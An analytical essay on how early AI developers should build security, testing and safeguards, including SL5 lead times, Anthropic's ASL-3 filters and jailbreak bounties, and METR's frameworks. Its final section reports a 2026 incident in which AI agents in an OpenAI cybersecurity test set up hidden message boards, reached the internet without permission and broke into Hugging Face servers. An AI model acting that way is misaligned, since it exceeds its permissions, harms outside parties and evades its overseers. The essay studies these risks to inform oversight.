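Estimates of how long SL5 will take vary, and all of them come from people who want the work to start soon. In May 2025, Thiergart said the Task Force aimed to create the option of SL5 within three years, although she thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two. She guessed that the effort was already about three years late. Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States is years away from being able to protect AI from the most capable states. He proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years, starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale facilities would follow and cost tens of billions of dollars. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

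Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 is mainly for a company close to fully automating its own AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. With a lead time of two to three years, work on SL5 should have started between early 2024 and early 2025, before the Task Force existed. If the deadline is instead 2028, when OpenAI expects to have automated researchers, work has to start by 2025 or 2026, or by 2023 if the lead time is five years.

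A developer that has missed the date for starting this work can still reduce the time it is exposed by starting now. In the meantime, it can use weaker protections or limit who uses the model and where. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect weights against state-backed programmes within about two years unless a company pauses development, perhaps for years, or prioritises security so heavily that the effect is similar. He opposes Anthropic taking either step unilaterally.

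The Task Force and Nevo both want developers to have the option of SL5 without paying for all of it immediately. The Task Force's target is for a developer to be able, after years of preparation, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Six months is still longer than most safety buffers allow. At growth of 9x a year, effective compute triples in six months. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute would need a 12x buffer, twice Anthropic's original figure, plus a margin for testing time and weak elicitation. The developer would therefore have to order the switch based on a forecast, or on results from a checkpoint well below the danger threshold.

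### The case for waiting

Nick Joseph says the most expensive protections can wait until a model requires them. That is consistent with the lead-time rule, which sets the latest time to start work but is not a reason to start earlier. The disagreement is over how much a developer should spend before it knows whether it will need the protection.

Waiting to build strong security avoids waste if it turns out not to be needed. Progress may slow, or tests may show that models remain less dangerous than people feared. A company that has spent heavily on shielded buildings would then have wasted money, computing power and its best engineers' time. Even if strong security is needed, the tools may be better and cheaper by then. In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement but considered it unready for production.

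A company that starts early can also build the wrong defenses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind, so a company could earn every common certificate and still have gaps. Developers may also be guarding the wrong asset. A later RAND report looked at algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Thiergart noted that a valuable secret can be a few lines of code. A rival that had the secrets and enough computing power could train its own model without stealing the original weights.

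The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether private vetting can work, whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand state attackers, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. A company that built to version 0.1 might have to redo some of the work.

These are good reasons to delay particular measures but weaker reasons to delay everything, because some of the uncertainty will remain until somebody builds a prototype. A pilot site would show how much isolation reduces productivity, but a company might learn very little about that by waiting another year. The rule also works best when a developer applies it to each part of a protection separately. Chip features and building layouts may have to come first, while the company can leave guards, daily procedures and extra monitoring until later.

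### Comparing the cost of starting with the cost of delay

This example puts numbers on the choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. All the other figures are invented to show the method.

A developer about to build such a data centre could include protection against state attackers from the start for an extra $60 million. If the developer leaves it out and later needs it, adding it will cost $100 million, plus $500 million for the year the site is idle. If the chance of needing it later is p, the expected cost of waiting is $600 million × p, which equals the $60 million cost of including it now when p is 10 per cent.

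As a middle course, the developer could spend $15 million early on the parts that are hardest to add later. If the need arises, it would pay another $60 million to finish the work and lose $250 million from a six-month delay. The expected cost is $15 million + $310 million × p.

| Chance of needing the protection | Build now | Prepare, then finish if needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $60 million | $21 million | $12 million |
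| 10% | $60 million | $46 million | $60 million |
| 30% | $60 million | $108 million | $180 million |

With these numbers, waiting is cheapest when the chance of needing the protection is below about 5 per cent, preparing is cheapest from there to about 15 per cent, and building now is cheapest above that. A developer can therefore have good reason to start on a protection even if it thinks it probably won't need it.

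The risk of building the wrong thing raises the bar. Let c be the cost of building now, F the full cost of a forced delay, and w the chance that the early work turns out to be useless. Building now beats waiting when:

p > c / (F × (1 − w))

If w is one half, the break-even chance in the example rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who doubts that anyone knows how to build SL5 should therefore want much stronger evidence before paying for all of it.

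The example counts only the developer's costs and leaves out the harm to everyone else if somebody steals a dangerous model, which is part of why Nevo expects markets to underinvest in security. It also assumes that the developer would stop and wait for the protection, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. A developer that continued without the protection would face lower costs from being late, while the public would bear more of the risk.

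### What happened with ASL-3 security

Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security counts as an early start under the rule. The company wrote the standard 20 months before it activated the protections, and it finished the work without having to halt training. Its choice of what to build in that time is more debatable.

Much of the effort went into limiting outbound data, which Anthropic calls egress bandwidth controls. These exploit the fact that model weights are large. RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes, while a typical written answer takes up a few kilobytes. If only a small amount of data can leave the systems that hold the weights, ordinary answers still get through but a thief has to copy the model very slowly. A 2-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to cross a link that carries one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes about six months, which gives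 the security team far longer to notice. (These speeds are illustrations. Anthropic's actual limits are not public.)

The limit can work against a flaw that nobody has found yet, because it does not depend on knowing how the attacker got in. But it does little to protect a secret that fits in a short message, and a busy service sends out a lot of legitimate data. A billion answers a day at 4 kilobytes each add up to 4 terabytes, enough to carry two copies of that model. A company therefore has to set limits close to the weights, or find other ways to tell answers from stolen data. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely hamper legitimate use.

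Karnofsky believes the policy pushed the company to build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he considers good. He also thinks the outbound limits were a pretty good bet, though he accepts that this is debatable. But he worries that a few prominent measures for protecting weights drew effort away from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against many kinds of attack.

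Staff also disagreed about the goal. Some thought that ASL-3 security had to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought that the standard did not require protection against such insiders, and he believes that Anthropic probably met this lower bar even without the outbound limits. If he is right, the limits, which were Anthropic's most visible security project, were unnecessary for the lower bar and insufficient for the higher one.

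This is the judgement of one insider with a stake in the outcome. He led the rewrite of the policy he was criticising, and he takes some responsibility for the earlier emphasis on weights. No outsider has published a comparison with what Anthropic would have done otherwise. But RAND's advice supports his concern. RAND recommended getting the controls at one level working well before investing in the next, and it placed hardware limits on output at SL4. A company that starts early has more time to build, but it can still spend that time on the wrong priorities.

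### Security goals and disclosures in late 2026

Anthropic has since moved towards the work that Karnofsky thought it had neglected. The main security goal in its roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, is "Leveling up across the board". The company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It recently added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more sites of its own. It has removed some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the list is.

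Anthropic also aims to keep central records of all critical AI development by 1 January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or worrying behaviour by staff or models. By the same date, it plans to have an automated system for investigating attacks, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published after several incidents in 2026, describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring and new practices for outside evaluators. Limits designed to stop a thief from copying weights do not cover everything a model might do from inside a test environment.

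Anthropic's attempt at longer-term preparation had less success. In February 2026 it promised to start one to three "moonshot" projects. *Previous goals* (2026) lists among the candidates a study of confidential computing and a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs, both relevant to the slowest parts of SL5. The company instead chose a tool for checking the source of a model's answers and a small mock-up of how its researchers would work under extreme security.

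The mock-up was supposed to simulate isolated networks and matching physical security. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the mock-up's first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on the broader improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had set aside the physical controls in favour of other work.

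Anthropic considers that goal broadly achieved. According to the Task Force, however, physical facilities are among the things a developer has to start on earliest, and Anthropic left them out. By Anthropic's own earliest estimate, its security work is also running late. The company thinks AI could transform research as soon as early 2027, but its main security goal is not due until July of that year.

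Other developers have disclosed less. Nevo examined the policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2025. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He found no concrete security measures or benchmarks in OpenAI's commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Rijo reported in 2026 that Google had later raised its level to "2+" for three types of dangerous AI.

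A published commitment may understate what a company does. OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the Task Force's work, although this doesn't mean they or their employers endorse its standard. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She stressed that this was her own assessment and that no company had stated its level publicly.

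## What an organisation learns by practising while the stakes are low

Staff learn to test a model under a training deadline, argue over an unclear result and repair a broken filter within days by doing that work. A company can't order this experience the way it can order a shielded room or a redesigned chip, even if those take years to arrive. This gives developers a further reason to start before their models are dangerous.

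In 2024, Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to Nick Joseph that Anthropic might need to do things that looked unreasonable for a model as weak as Claude 3, because it could have a far more dangerous one within a year or two. He said that a company that only prepares its protections never gets the "gritty experience" of using them every day.

The argument depends on four premises:

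- Testing and protecting models well takes practice as well as good plans.
- Mistakes cost less while models are weak.
- What staff learn on weak models still helps with stronger ones.
- There may be no time to learn once models are dangerous.

Anthropic has published most of the relevant record, so much of the evidence is one company's account of itself.

### The first full round of tests

Anthropic published its thresholds before it had finished the tests for them. Claude 3 was the first model to go through the process, and Joseph told 80,000 Hours that much of the work was creating the tests. The training plan depended on the tests being ready in time. Several teams took part, including many researchers who normally worked on making Claude more capable, because they were the best at elicitation.

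Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) lists what the company's teams had learned by May of that year. Multiple-choice questions were quick to write and run, but too constrained to resemble a real attack. Trials with people gave a meaningful signal only if the company found good experts for comparison, recruited enough participants and did the statistics carefully. Tasks that a model attempts alone needed realistic virtual environments, which took a lot of engineering. As precautions for these tasks, staff also had to block harmful outputs, isolate the vulnerable machines and, when a task involved the open internet, review the model's use of tools by hand.

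Outside experts helped most in quick rounds of revision. They could see when a test was much too easy or too hard, or had little to do with the threat it was supposed to measure. An engineer who knows a lot about language models but little about viruses could easily miss these problems.

Anthropic also set up an internal team to challenge its own safety work. The team said the Claude 3 Opus tests might not have drawn out everything the model could do. Its comments went to the board with the test results, and Anthropic summarised them in a report to the US Department of Commerce.

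All this supports the claim that testing takes practice, but not that every developer has to get the practice itself. Anthropic hoped that outside firms would offer tests as a service to companies with fewer resources. In 2024 Joseph thought this was not yet practical, because there were no established testers whom everyone trusted. Even if an outside firm supplied an excellent biology test, the developer's own managers would still have to fit it into a training run and decide what to do about an unclear result.

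### Four mistakes on models that could do little harm

After a year under its policy, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept its own rules. It published four shortfalls in October 2024.

| What went wrong | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | The extra days allowed better elicitation | It clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
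| Staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without first amending the policy | The new tests were stronger and the rule was ambiguous | It rewrote the rule and said it would clarify ambiguities proactively |
| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts | An internal report had disclosed the gaps, and a large underestimate was unlikely | It began tracking such gaps systematically |
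| Staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the 6x safety buffer | Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence | It dropped the fixed buffer in favour of arguments and rough forecasts |

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track whether staff were following it.

The elicitation gap is the clearest case of a mistake that did little harm because it came early. Project Naptime had shown that better elicitation can raise a score substantially, so a similar gap near a danger threshold could hide a dangerous model. In 2024 the gap led to an awkward disclosure and a tracking system. The buffer problem also did little harm because it came early. If a company had found out that it couldn't confirm its buffer when a dangerous model was already in training, it would have had no margin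 to fall back on.

Anthropic's reasoning was partly circular. It considered its errors harmless because it thought its models were weak, and it thought so partly because of tests that contained the errors. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company later tested a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and still found it far enough below the weapons threshold to release with ordinary protections. The 2024 models were therefore very probably below the threshold too, which removes most of the worry about the circular reasoning.

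It is less clear how much of Anthropic's response was learning. For three of the four shortfalls, the company changed the written rule. The late tests overran a three-month interval by about 3 per cent, and the company doubled the interval. Its reason was better elicitation, which is a real lesson from practice. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was bad or because it was good but inconvenient.

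Public mistakes also harm a company when its models are harmless. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that a very precise rule can turn out to be wrong, and that a company may lose credibility when it has to change one. But mistakes are likely to do more harm as models become more capable. The 2026 incidents in which models acted outside their test environments showed that the tests themselves are also likely to become more dangerous.

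### Getting a whole company to run a safeguard

Making Claude resist jailbreaks required cooperation between departments that had different managers and, in Holden Karnofsky's account, different ideas about what was dangerous. Any of them could accidentally weaken the protection, for example by granting too many exemptions or by failing to update its systems when the filters changed.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, took part in many decisions outside the safety teams and met regularly with people from the departments involved. Karnofsky reported to the officer and advised teams on what the ASL-3 standard required. He thinks that without a public goal backed by the leadership, only some staff would have prioritised the work, and Claude would have remained easy to jailbreak. He is much less sure that the result was worth the effort.

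Anthropic had recognised the need for central coordination in its first year and was building a team to provide it. Staff in engineering, research, communications and finance already reviewed each other's work, so they readily accepted a rule that several people must approve access to model weights.

Anthropic also tested its new filters before it needed them. It put them around Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not require ASL-3 protection, and ran a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne. Outside researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that work reliably across the questions in a subject. Anyone who found one would only have reached a model that Anthropic already considered safe to release without the filters. The bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes by the time it launched Claude Opus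 4 in May 2025. The company said it acted early to be ready before it had to apply the protections, and to start refining them, which it expected to keep doing.

Staff sometimes learned things they had not set out to learn. At Anthropic, they had to find out what data was leaving the systems that held the model weights, and how, before they could limit it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that this work improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company now knows more about its own networks, even if the limits turn out to be less useful than other security measures.

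### What writing the safeguards report exposed

Anthropic wrote a document for its board and the public arguing that its new protections met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found the writing itself useful. Staff had to gather information from many parts of the company in one place, which helped them see much better where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument the rest depended on.

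The public version is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make and use a weapon. To get them, the person would probably need a universal jailbreak, and the filters make those hard to find. As evidence, Anthropic describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50.

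Anthropic then explains why these figures might overstate how well the deployed system resists attack. The challenge tested earlier filters. The deployed ones were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. Attackers might also ask questions that are easier to get answered than the eight in the challenge. At launch the deployed filters covered only biological weapons, which were not the subject of the challenge.

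Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make a model less useful. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned about 69 per cent as many points as answers from an unrestricted model. But the company concedes that participants probably stopped improving an answer once it passed, and on one question the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unrestricted ones.

Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against some other threats. An attacker might need only a little help, might quickly get a complete plan from the model and carry it out alone, or might take a route to a weapon that the company had not focused on. Anthropic considers these threats less likely but says it is uncertain about their relative likelihood. A company that had never tried to write out its case might not have known how much the case depended on a judgement about how long an attacker needs to keep asking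 questions.

The document later affected everyday decisions. Karnofsky says that when staff consider changing a filter or exempting a customer, people often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This discourages careless changes but leaves the company free to make changes when it has a good reason.

Anthropic later used written risk assessments of this kind for a different danger, the risk that a model might cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) covered Claude Opus 4, which the company had already decided was below the threshold at which its policy would require such an assessment. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report as a trial of future outside checks. In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and later that month it made regular risk reports part of its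 policy.

### How much carries over to stronger models

That sequence is good evidence that procedures carry over from one risk to another. Staff who had learned to write a detailed case about weapons filters could use the same skills to write one about sabotage, even though sabotage involves different tests and experts.

The protections themselves carry over less completely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a separate threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. For such models, the company plans protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3 and covering more kinds of use, so its filters, monitoring and bounties will remain useful. But the ASL-3 filters are meant to stop people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, while this threshold concerns teams that might have millions of dollars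 and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

Anthropic says in its recommendations for the whole industry that models above this threshold would probably need security at around SL4, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Years of practice against amateurs can teach a company how to operate a filter and respond to a jailbreak, but they teach it much less about keeping out professionals.

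Tests can lose their value even faster. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biological tests that it could run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer settled whether the models had dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such slow studies finish. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling out that capability required more subjective judgement than it would like.

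The skill of designing a trial is still useful in this situation, but a collection of quiz questions from 2024 is not. A developer that measures its capacity by the number of tests it has already built will overestimate how prepared it is. It needs a team that can replace those tests quickly.

### Whether there will be time to learn later

Joseph agreed with Wiblin that Anthropic had to plan ahead, but he thought it could do much of this through normal business planning. Companies routinely prepare for commercial deadlines, and once a release depends on safety work, they have a reason to prepare for that too. He told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic applied extreme caution to harmless models, people would miss out on a lot of benefits and would probably respond, "You're crazy. Why are you doing this?"

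That is a strong reason not to turn on every protection years ahead, but a weaker reason not to practise, given how long Anthropic took to learn. The company published its first lessons 8 months after its policy, completed its compliance review after 13 months and activated ASL-3 after 20. At tenfold growth a year, a 6x buffer would last only about nine months, so a company that began learning when a test triggered would probably use up the buffer before it was ready, unless it stopped training. Some of Anthropic's 20 months went on research that nobody has to repeat, and a second attempt should be quicker, but only a company that has already made a first attempt gets the full benefit.

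Latecomers can copy some of the work. Anthropic notes that some companies have built filters for biological weapons similar to its own. A company can learn how to train a filter from published reports, but they are less help in getting its engineers, sales staff and managers to agree on which customers to exempt.

Practice can also be much cheaper than full protection. The bounty on Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a limited trial, and a company can hold a drill without affecting customers. Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to hold exercises for incidents such as a pause in training, a security breach involving model weights, or a jailbreak severe enough that it had to restrict access. OpenAI also called for safety drills at least once a year in its 2023 framework. These documents describe plans and don't show how well staff performed in any drill.

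Anthropic named nuclear security and aerospace among the fields it hoped to learn from, while accepting that neither was a perfect analogy. Nuclear reactor operators can rehearse known types of accident on a machine that changes little from year to year, but each new generation of AI models has abilities that are hard to anticipate. Staff at an AI developer may rehearse with one model and face the emergency with another that can do things the first could not. Drills are therefore most useful for the parts of the response that stay the same, such as who can halt a training run, how to reach them at night and how quickly engineers can cut off access.

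### How practice can mislead or stall

Repeated testing can become a formality. Karnofsky worries that staff who think a required protection is unreasonable may focus on satisfying its wording and neglect its purpose. Anthropic's first-year review contains a mild example of a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose. The tests that finished three days late broke the rule, but the company says the delay made them better. An internal team that looks for weaknesses provides some protection against testing becoming a formality, provided that managers act on what it finds.

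A clean record with safeguards can mislead people too, as the simulations by Bova and colleagues showed for tests. If nobody uses a company's model to build a weapon, the filters may be working, the model may be too weak to help, or nobody may have tried. A bug bounty is better evidence than a year without incidents because skilled people are definitely trying to get past the filters, but the result applies only to the filters and questions they were given.

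Anthropic's success with ASL-3 also did little to propel its work towards ASL-4. In 2024 Joseph told 80,000 Hours that someone from a safety team asked him every week when the first ASL-3 model would arrive. The teams had to be ready whenever a model reached the relevant capability, and they worried about holding up the whole company. Karnofsky saw no such urgency in the preparations for ASL-4. People generally understood that standard to require protecting the weights against state-backed attackers, which seemed daunting and abstract. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the company would not have to meet the standard soon. The prospect of having to stop also put pressure on the company's judgements about risk.

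Anthropic originally promised to define the next level before going ahead with models that needed ASL-3. By May 2025 it had written down thresholds for that level but still planned to specify most of the protections in a future update. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argues that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises by releasing Claude Opus 4.

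Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he would run a faster five kilometres by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. Anthropic now chooses its roadmap goals this way, and for each one staff ask who would have to be involved and whether those people think it is feasible. This approach should keep people working and learning, but it also favours protections that a company already has some idea how to build. A developer could therefore meet all its goals and still be unable to protect a model from the strongest attackers.

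## Which models and which stages of development are covered

A developer that decides to start early must still choose which models to cover. Many companies train general-purpose models that are weaker than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those three developers also use models that the public never sees. Covering all of these would cost far more than covering a few flagship products. But a narrow scope is also risky, because the best-documented incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that its developer never planned to release.

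### Developers behind the frontier

Early testing looks most wasteful at a company whose best model is far weaker than models already on the market. If a stronger model gives little help with weapons, a weaker one probably gives less, and a small company has few biologists or security engineers to spare to confirm this.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for such companies to adapt. It puts a cheap check in front of the expensive ones. The company treats a model as safe to develop and release, at least as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, while three conditions hold:

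- The model scores below a chosen line on every listed test of general ability, such as exam questions, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a chosen line on every listed test related to a particular danger, such as questions about laboratory protocols or tasks in finding software flaws.
- The company has not given it special training on chemical or biological data.

The more expensive work begins as soon as one condition fails. The company might, for example, run trials in which people without technical expertise attempt safe tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, with and without the model. It must match its security to what the model can do, and an outside party must approve its argument that the next round of scaling will not cross a danger threshold without the right protections. If the company can't confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting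 the full evaluation, it stops frontier development until it can.

METR advises setting the danger-related lines well below the scores of human experts and leading models. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 per cent and GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company sets its line at 45 per cent. A model that scores 40 per cent stays in the cheap tier, while one that scores 50 per cent triggers the full evaluation, even though it did worse than GPT-4o. METR left the actual scores for each company to fill in, so a company could choose lenient ones. The company also forecasts how much more training would take its models over the lines and discusses the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. That should give it some time to prepare for the full evaluation.

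This answers most of the complaint about waste. The first tier uses existing public benchmarks, and a company knows without testing whether it has trained a model on biological data. Even in the second tier, a company can sometimes save effort by showing that its model is generally weaker than one that another developer has already tested and reported on.

Keeping the lines in the right place is harder. METR's example sets them at the early-2024 frontier, and a general-purpose model that could compete for customers in late 2026 would probably score above that. A company might then want to raise its lines to keep pace with the leaders, but a model isn't safe just because it trails them. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so by October 2026 a developer 17 months behind Anthropic would have a model about as capable as the one that prompted that decision.

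A company should raise a testing cutoff only when someone has thoroughly tested a stronger model and found it safe. For example, Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was well below its weapons threshold might justify a higher cutoff for biology tests, but it is not evidence about hacking.

A company that publishes a model's weights needs to be more cautious, because it can't withdraw the model after a mistake and users can remove the trained refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test both an unrestricted version of a model and the finished product. Testing the unrestricted version shows what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, and this test matters most when the weights are published. Testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards work.

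In early 2025, few companies reported results for both the finished model and a version that seldom refused requests. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported results only for a version that seldom refused, without defining "seldom", and Google only for the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta's public result on weapons for Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, was a single sentence that did not make clear which version Meta had tested. DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Even METR's low-cost tier would have given the public more information about some of these developers' models.

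### Why a test before release can come too late

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argues that a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model or using it internally. Somebody might steal the weights, or employees might secretly misuse the model. The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Carmakers run crash tests before selling a car because the main risk is to the people who use it, but a test just before an AI model's launch cannot prevent harm that happens earlier.

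Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A developer can stop using a model internally or take it off sale, and the risk from that use ends. But once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the developer never trains or runs the model again. Developers therefore have to base security on a forecast of the model's capabilities, because someone could steal the weights before the first test result arrives.

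METR wants developers, at a minimum, to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends better forecasts, monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published policies that cover models the public can't use. METR still supports testing before release, which it considers probably necessary but insufficient.

A developer could reply that unfinished models are very hard to test. A model in training may change every week, so staff might finish a careful evaluation of a version they have already replaced. Anthropic found even a three-month cycle too short for thorough tests. Later training may also add abilities that no test of the early version could have found. In addition, developers don't always have a convenient unrestricted version to test. Bowen and colleagues point out that a developer may train a model to be useful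 and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, in which case staff have to make a separate version for testing.

That is a convincing objection to a full evaluation of every version. But much of what METR asks for doesn't depend on knowing exactly what the current version can do. Access limits and logs make misuse by staff harder whichever version they are using, and monitoring can detect a model's bad behaviour as it happens. A developer could run cheap automated tests during training, leave the thorough evaluation until just before many staff or autonomous agents start using the model, and keep monitoring throughout.

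### What current frameworks and laws cover

METR described the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks of the time as focused on testing before release. This was partly a matter of emphasis, since both companies had also planned tests during training. The larger differences are in what a developer must do with a result. The table compares five texts, including two legal rules as summarised in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

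| Text | Coverage before release | What the developer must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Publish an analysis within 30 days and cover the model in risk reports | The 30 days run from the company's own judgement |
| OpenAI's framework (2023) | Models in training, at every increase of more than twofold in effective compute | Match security to the risk; stop capability work at "critical" | Development can continue at "high" |
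| Google DeepMind's framework (2024) | Models in training, at every sixfold increase | Apply a mitigation plan after a warning | The plan weighs risks against benefits |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Signing is only one way to show compliance with the law |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers' models, including those deployed internally | Publish a framework for managing the risks | It is unclear what counts as breaking one's own framework |

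Anthropic's rule is the most specific of these about internal use. It automatically covers any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In later risk reports, Anthropic must also reassess whether its decisions to deploy such models between reports still seem reasonable.

But publication can come well after the risk begins. Suppose Anthropic's staff start using a model on 1 March and the company decides on 1 May that it poses significantly greater risks. The analysis is due by 31 May, three months after use began. The 30-day rule also leaves out internal models whose only new danger is skill with biological or chemical weapons.

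The omission is consistent with Anthropic's approach to weapons risk. In October 2024, it stopped requiring intensive red-teaming for internal use under ASL-3 and relied on access controls and monitoring instead. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The company reasoned that the weapons danger came from many people having a model without safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

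That makes sense for a model that helps amateurs, because a few vetted employees add little to the number of possible attackers. It makes less sense for a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, since one malicious employee might be enough to carry out an attack. Anthropic recognises a similar problem with models that can automate AI research in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks a developer with such models should be able to show that even insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe, though it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

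Outsiders with access to internal models could check what a publishing rule does not cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent testers with access similar to an employee's. He wants the law to require them. A framework text on METR's website (METR, 2025) is broader in scope than Anthropic's 30-day rule. It applies to any frontier model that a company develops, sells or uses, and has a section for reports on the risks of internal use.

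California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. The effect of these fines depends on what the frameworks contain, and many contain little that an outsider could enforce. Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, under a policy it has since rewritten, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

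These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The findings still show two gaps in scope that turned out to matter in 2026. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not listed in advance, and their plans for a model escaping human control mostly described research still to do.

### Models that reached real systems during tests

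In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved. OpenAI had not intended to release the research model publicly, so a policy that covered only models awaiting release would not have applied to it.

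According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The behaviour began in training, two months before the breach:

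| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents in a place not meant for communication |
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using this message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the problems it had found and later resumed its cybersecurity tests |
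| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test runs |

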